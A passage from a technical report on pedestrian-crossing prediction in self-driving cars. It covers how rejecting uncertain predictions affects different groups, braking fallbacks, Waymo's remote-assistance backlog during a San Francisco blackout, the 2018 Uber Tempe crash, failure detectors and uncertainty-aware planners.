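A guarantee that holds on average across pedestrians can fail badly for one group. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, containment of 94% for adults and 54% for children still averages 90%. An engineer could compute a separate radius for children from held-out recordings, but the car would then have to recognise which pedestrians are children, and the recordings would need to include enough of them.

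Rejection can make such a gap wider. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in which networks tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

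Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the rule rejected more predictions. On a set of sentence pairs, rejecting half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to predict hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell. The network's most confident predictions about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

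The effect follows from how confidence is distributed. A prediction's margin is its confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. In a made-up example, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the rule rejects every prediction with a confidence below 1.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy before rejection | Accuracy after rejection | Predictions kept |
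|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| B | 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves like these, rejection raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. Wheelchair users might be a group like C if a crossing model had learned to rely on leg movement and so confidently predicted that they would not cross. In the table, the car would also have a usable prediction for group A about twice as often as for the others.

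Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to do well on the worst group instead of on average. Rejection then improved accuracy in every group at similar rates. This training requires group labels in the data, so someone would have to mark which pedestrians are children or use a wheelchair.

No published study appears to report crossing errors or rejection rates separately for children, wheelchair users or people at night. The closest evidence is on pedestrian detection. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that all 24 leading methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found the same tendency in eight newer detectors, with an average difference in miss rate of 20% overall, 22% by day and 25% at night. Skin tone made almost no difference by day. At night the detectors missed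 dark-skinned people about 3% more often, but this was not statistically significant.

Part of the problem may be that parked cars hide small people more completely. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors and found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

For other groups, there are reasons for concern but no measurements. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) warns that research on pedestrians and self-driving cars nearly always assumes an able-bodied person, and that the resulting models could misjudge someone crossing in a wheelchair. The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reports that older people take longer to cross and move their heads more as they cross. Many crossing models use walking speed or head direction, so their typical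 errors for older people could differ from those in a held-out set of mostly younger people.

Missed detections also limit what a guarantee covers. If an engineer calibrates a threshold on held-out pedestrians that the car's own detector found, the guaranteed error rate does not count the children the detector missed.

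## What the car does when a prediction is withheld

Without a prediction, the planner must still choose a speed, and it has very little time.

### Thirty metres at 40 km/h

Suppose the software in a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) withholds its prediction about a woman standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. At constant speed, the car will reach her in 2.7 seconds. If the software and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car travels 5.6 metres before it begins to slow and another $v^2/2a$ metres before it stops, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its deceleration.

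| Braking | Deceleration | Distance to stop, with the delay | How long the car can wait before deciding to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2 m/s² | 36 m | too late already; it reaches her at 18 km/h |
| Normal | 3 m/s² | 26 m | 0.35 s |
| Firm | 4 m/s² | 21 m | 0.8 s |
| Emergency | 7 m/s² | 14 m | 1.4 s |

These figures assume a dry road. On a wet one, the car might not manage the hardest braking.

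### Slowing down as if she might cross

The car could treat the pedestrian as a possible crosser and brake gently at once. Gentle braking alone would not stop the car in time, but it would make a later stop much easier. Suppose she steps out 1.5 seconds after the software withheld the prediction, and the car responds half a second later. If it has been braking at 2 m/s², it has 10 metres left and can stop by braking at 3.3 m/s². If it has kept its speed, it has 7.8 metres left and must brake at 7.9 m/s², an emergency stop. If she turns away instead, the car that braked can speed up again and loses about 0.4 seconds.

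Human drivers do much the same. Herman and colleagues recorded a driver who began to brake lightly on recognising that a pedestrian meant to cross, and kept a time gap of at least two seconds. At constant speed, the gap would have shrunk to half a second. They propose that a self-driving car imitate this by protecting a "comfort zone", the stretch of road it will cover in the next three seconds. At 40 km/h the zone is 33 metres long, and it shrinks as the car slows. The car reacts if a pedestrian is too likely to be inside a future zone.

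The more predictions the software withholds, the more time the car loses by slowing. At 40 km/h, a kilometre takes 90 seconds. If the software withheld 20 predictions along a kilometre of busy shopping street, and each delayed the car by 0.4 seconds, the trip would take 9% longer. Passengers would also feel the car brake 20 times, mostly for people who were not going to cross.

### Falling back on a simpler forecast

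Herman and colleagues' rule needs a forecast to compare with the comfort zone. When the learned forecast is unreliable, the car can use one based on simple physics instead, such as one that assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, tested how well a car drives using such a forecast. They used nuPlan, a benchmark in which a planner controls a simulated car among other vehicles that react to it. They gave the same planner forecasts from a constant-velocity model, from Trajectron++, or from HAICU, a version of Trajectron++ that can also use uncertainty estimates for each road user's type. The driving score combines progress, comfort and safety, and higher is better.

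| Forecast | Driving score, 3 s ahead | Driving score, 8 s ahead | Average error of the best path, 3 s | Average error of the best path, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57 m | 3.87 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.33 m | 4.71 m |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.38 m | 5.70 m |

The simulated car drove better on constant-velocity forecasts than on Trajectron++ forecasts at both three and eight seconds, although Trajectron++ was clearly more accurate at three seconds. The standard errors of the driving scores are 0.04 to 0.06, so the difference in driving is clear only at eight seconds. Shah and colleagues point out that many nuPlan vehicles move at a nearly constant speed. Withheld predictions would more often involve road users who are about to change what they are doing, so constant-velocity forecasts would probably do worse on those cases than they did here.

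A constant-velocity forecast is a poor fallback for the woman at the kerb. Because she is standing still, it keeps her there for all 2.7 seconds. This is the same as predicting "not crossing" with certainty, which the rejection rule is meant to prevent.

The opposite approach is to consider every position she could reach. By the time the car arrives, she could be anywhere within 4 metres if she walks at 1.5 metres per second, or within 8 if she runs at 3 metres per second. She could reach the car's path in about a second. A planner that allowed for all these positions would brake for almost everyone on the pavement of a narrow street.

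The planner can narrow the range of positions by assuming that people obey traffic rules, as *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) does when planning around hidden road users. This assumption is riskier to make about pedestrians than about cars, because many pedestrians cross where they are not supposed to.

### Keeping two plans open

A planner can also act on the likelier future for as long as it can still escape from the worse one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes a method of this kind:

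1. Start with a plan that is safe whatever the others do.
2. At each step, look for a hopeful plan that would still leave a safe fallback at the next step, for every position the other road users could reach by then.
3. If there is such a plan, follow it for one step. If not, carry out the fallback found at the step before.

The car then always has a safe plan, provided that it starts in a safe state and has not underestimated where others can go.

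For the woman at the kerb, the hopeful plan might be to drive past and the fallback to brake at 4 m/s². The fallback remains available for 0.8 seconds if the car keeps its speed, and for 2.0 seconds if it brakes gently while it waits. By then the woman may have looked at the car, turned away or stepped forward, and the software may no longer need to withhold its prediction. If she never crosses, braking gently delays the car by about 0.7 seconds. Shah and colleagues' planner uses a related idea. Its first action has to suit all the forecast futures, and only the later actions differ between them.

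Other designs keep the fallback in separate software. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and co-authors that monitors a learned controller. The system computes which states the vehicle could reach in the next moments and passes control to a simpler safety controller if any of them is unsafe. The review also covers systems in which a large language model chooses or composes the fallback while the robot is running. One of these, FORTRESS, accepts a new fallback unless it is close to a known failure, so this check does not protect against failures nobody has seen.

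### Stopping

The car can stop for the woman within 26 metres at normal braking. Stopping and then returning to 40 km/h adds about 4.6 seconds to the trip, plus however long the car stands still. A driver behind may not expect the stop.

Stopping is less safe than it seems when the software uses it only as a last resort. The driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each candidate plan against a safety score before using it. If no plan passes, it brakes cautiously, but the braking does not have to pass the check, so the paper gives weaker assurance for it than for a checked plan.

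A stopped car also needs a way to decide when to start again. If the woman is waiting for the car to pass and the car is waiting for her to decide, neither moves. A related failure in robotics is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its forecasts for a crowd leave no space that counts as safe. Waiting helps if the uncertainty comes from the woman's indecision, because she will eventually do something, but not if it comes from a street unlike the training data, because the street will be just as unfamiliar a minute later.

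### Asking a remote assistant

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help if they are unsure what to do. This help would come too late for the woman at the kerb, because an assistant would have about a second to receive the request, look at the video, decide and answer. Remote assistance is useful mainly when a car has already stopped or can safely stop.

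A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left nearly a third of the city without electricity and many traffic lights dark, and many Waymo cars asked for human confirmation at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits until someone answers, according to the company's later filing to California's regulator (Waymo, 2026).

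The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the other cars by hand. Some of the stops had causes other than dark traffic lights, such as ordinary congestion. On the same day, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

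The delays also affected emergency services. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials and Waymo later agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the local transport authority's summary of a city hearing.

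The requests concerned traffic lights and were not triggered by uncertainty about pedestrians. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. It is still relevant to rejecting pedestrian predictions, because a system that sends uncertain cases to people needs enough people to answer them. If ten assistants each handle two requests a minute, they can keep up with 15 requests a minute. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 15 minutes. A rejection rate measured on ordinary days would not predict such a backlog, because snow, smoke or a power cut can make a whole fleet uncertain at once.

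Waymo's remedies reduce the number of requests and speed up the response to them. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can treat dark signals as expected and proceed without sending a request.

### Handing over to a driver

If a person is at the wheel, the software can hand over control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. At 40 km/h, the car covers 111 metres in that time, so a handover for the woman at the kerb would have to begin when she was almost four times as far away. A driver needs a second or so to brake even when watching the road, and longer when reading.

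On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. In its final report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
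|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
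| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's past track, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began what Uber called "action suppression". It held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

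The operator had been looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. When the one-second suppression ended, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because its design did not allow full braking only to soften an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

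Without the suppression, the car would probably still have hit her, but more slowly. It was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 29 km/h if it had taken full effect at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The software withheld its reaction to a detected hazard for a fixed time, whatever its confidence in the prediction, so this was not a pedestrian-uncertainty threshold either. The seconds before the suppression are more relevant to rejection. The software in effect fell back on predicting that objects it could not identify would stay where they were, and it treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

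A more cautious fallback would have had time to stop the car. When the software first classified the woman as unknown, she was about 100 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 76 metres with normal braking. But that fallback would also have braked for other objects the software failed to identify, which is the kind of false alarm Uber wanted to avoid.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make the impact less severe.

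### Detecting only the errors that matter to the plan

All these fallbacks have drawbacks, so a car should not use them when a prediction error would not affect its driving. If the software predicts that the woman will stay at the kerb and she walks away from the road, the forecast is wrong but harmless. The performance measure that Herman and colleagues propose accounts for this by scoring only whether a model predicts people entering the car's comfort zone. In a made-up example, a model with inaccurate forecasts for people on the pavement scored about as well as a perfect one, because the errors could not affect the car.

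Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector on the same principle. It uses the planner's own cost function, which gives a high value to bad situations, such as being close to another road user. The detector works as follows:

1. Sample $M$ possible paths for each road user from the forecasting network.
2. Compute what each path would cost the car at each future moment.
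3. When that moment arrives, compute the cost that has actually occurred.
4. Raise an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as all the sampled costs, or all but the $n$ highest.

If the woman steps towards the car's path when nearly all the samples had her standing still, the actual cost is higher than the sampled costs and the detector raises an alarm. If she walks away, the cost falls and there is no alarm. A planner usually samples paths and computes their costs anyway, so the extra calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

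Farid and colleagues define a failure as an actual cost in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted costs. They prove a limit on the rate of false alarms and another on the rate of misses:

$$\text{false alarms} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{misses} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

Suppose there are 20 samples, the top fraction is 10%, and the alarm sounds only when the actual cost is at least as high as every sample. A false alarm then requires that none of the samples fell in the top 10%. The probability of that is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, which is the limit on false alarms. The limit on misses is the probability that at least one sample fell there, which is 88%. The two limits always add up to 1, so tightening one loosens the other.

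| Alarm when the actual cost reaches | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses |
|---|---|---|
| the highest of 20 samples | 12% | 88% |
| the second highest | 39% | 61% |
| the third highest | 68% | 32% |
| the fourth highest | 87% | 13% |

Both worst cases occur when the actual cost is right at the edge of the top 10%. If the actual cost is so high that only 1% of predicted costs exceed it, the chance that at least one of 20 samples exceeds it is 18%, so the detector misses far fewer serious failures. Farid and colleagues regard the sum of 1 as a weakness of their proof, not of the detector.

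They tested it on 260 nuPlan driving scenarios, using forecasts from Trajectron++. People checked 2,568 forecasts by eye and marked only 3.5% as having failed in a way that mattered to the car. The next table shows each detector at its best threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
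| Worst-case positions | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the actual path | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood detector raises an alarm when something happens that the forecast had given a low probability, whether or not it matters to the car. It performed worst by a wide margin. Two other detectors that use the planner's cost scored 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the gain seems to come from using the cost rather than from the details of this method. The worst-case detector, which assumes that others move as dangerously as they can, raised nearly three times as many false alarms as Farid and colleagues' detector.

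Because failures were rare, most alarms from even the best detector were false. It caught about 83 of roughly 90 failures and raised about 208 false alarms. The proven limits also held only in part. When set to miss at most 5% of failures, the detector missed 13.9%, because the people labeling the forecasts counted more cases as failures than a cutoff at the top 5% of costs did.

The results do not separate pedestrians from vehicles. In one example from nuScenes, the network predicted that a pedestrian near a crosswalk would stand still, but the person moved quickly towards the car. The detector flagged this case, but the worst-case method did not.

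The detector responds only after a forecast has started to fail. Suppose the woman at the kerb steps out after one second and the detector triggers immediately. The brakes act half a second later, when the car has 13.3 metres left and needs to decelerate at 4.6 m/s² to stop. If an uncertainty score had already made the car slow gently, 2.9 m/s² would be enough. A car could use both, with the uncertainty score as an early warning that is often wrong and the cost detector as a later, more reliable one.

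### Passing the uncertainty to the planner

Rejection gives a planner only two options, to use a forecast or ignore it. A planner that receives the whole forecast, including its uncertainty, can adjust by degrees. It might slow slightly for a pedestrian with a 5% probability of crossing, brake gently at 30% and stop at 80%. A rule that withholds every forecast from 5% up to 80% would treat the pedestrians at 5% and 30% alike.

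Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024) tested this with pedestrians in *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*. They simulated a car driving at up to 15 km/h through an area near a Hamburg station that vehicles and pedestrians share. The pedestrians followed paths recorded there. The car learned to drive by trial and error, with penalties for collisions, for coming too close to people and for being where the forecast collision probability was above 10%.

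The paper's main result is that the planner had 40% fewer collisions with the uncertainty than without it. The collision rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the test had only about 62 runs, so this means roughly two collisions instead of three. Another table gives 0.02, which would be one collision. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

| Planner | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Learned, no forecast | 0.07 |
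| Learned, no forecast, larger penalty for being close to people at speed | 0.02 |
| Learned, forecast without uncertainty | 0.05 |
| Learned, forecast with uncertainty | 0.02 or 0.03 |
| Rule-based, forecast without uncertainty | 0.07 |
| Rule-based, overconfident uncertainty | 0.09 |
| Rule-based, improved uncertainty | 0.05 |

The second row is the most relevant to withheld predictions. A car that had no forecasts but had learned to slow down near people collided about as rarely as the one with forecasts and uncertainty. However, it ran out of time more often, in 9% of runs compared with 2% or 3%.

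The last three rows suggest that a poor uncertainty estimate can be worse than none. The true position fell inside the overconfident forecasts' 99% region only about 57% of the time. Golchoubian and colleagues raised this share to about 98% by adding a term to the training loss that penalises forecasts when the true position is far outside the predicted spread. The collision rates again differ by only a few runs. The simulated pedestrians also did not react to the car, so none stopped for it or hurried out of its way.

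The reward for reaching the goal mattered at least as much as uncertainty did. When Golchoubian and colleagues cut that reward to a tenth, the car had no collisions. With ten times the reward, its collision rate was 0.07.

Shah and colleagues found a similar result for vehicles. HAICU's forecasts had larger average errors than Trajectron++'s, but the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ at eight seconds. They attribute this to HAICU's better uncertainty estimates, since their planner steers around the area where each vehicle is forecast to be. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because HAICU gave higher likelihoods to what happened but had about the same calibration error as Trajectron++. nuPlan does not record the car's uncertainty about each road user's type, so HAICU could not use the information it was designed for.

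They also multiplied the predicted variances by factors from a quarter to five. With HAICU, smaller variances let the car make more progress but left it closer to a collision. The time to collision fell from 3.2 seconds at the original variance to 2.3 seconds at a quarter of it. The overall score was highest at a third of the original variance, 0.77 compared with 0.73, but the difference was within the margin of error. At five times the variance, the score fell to 0.64. With Trajectron++, the results followed no clear pattern.

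If the uncertainty is accurate, passing it to the planner is better than rejecting the prediction, because the planner loses no information. Rejection is useful when the uncertainty itself may be wrong, as it is for the scooter rider to whom a network gives a crossing probability of 0.998, which a planner would treat as accurate. The software could combine the two methods by normally giving the planner the full forecast and, when a scene novelty score is high, replacing it with a much wider one, such as every position the person could reach.

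### Standards and published practice

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a crossing model misjudges a pedestrian without any fault in its hardware or code. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar thinking to AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and their monitoring after release. Neither prescribes an uncertainty score or a threshold for pedestrian predictions. A developer could offer a rejection rule as one measure for reducing the risk, but would also have to show that the fallback is safe.

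The UN's global rules for automated driving systems, which its vehicle-regulation forum scheduled for adoption in 2026, take a similar approach. They require manufacturers to have a safety management system, document an argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it once it is on the road.

California's regulator directly measures one downside of caution by counting a "stoppage event" whenever a self-driving car stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its figures for the day of the power cut but maintained that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

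Operators give little detail about their thresholds. In its two descriptions of the power cut, Waymo explains why its cars ask for confirmation, but not what score triggers a request or how many requests the cars made. Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for braking and one second for suppression appear in the NTSB's report because the agency investigated a death.
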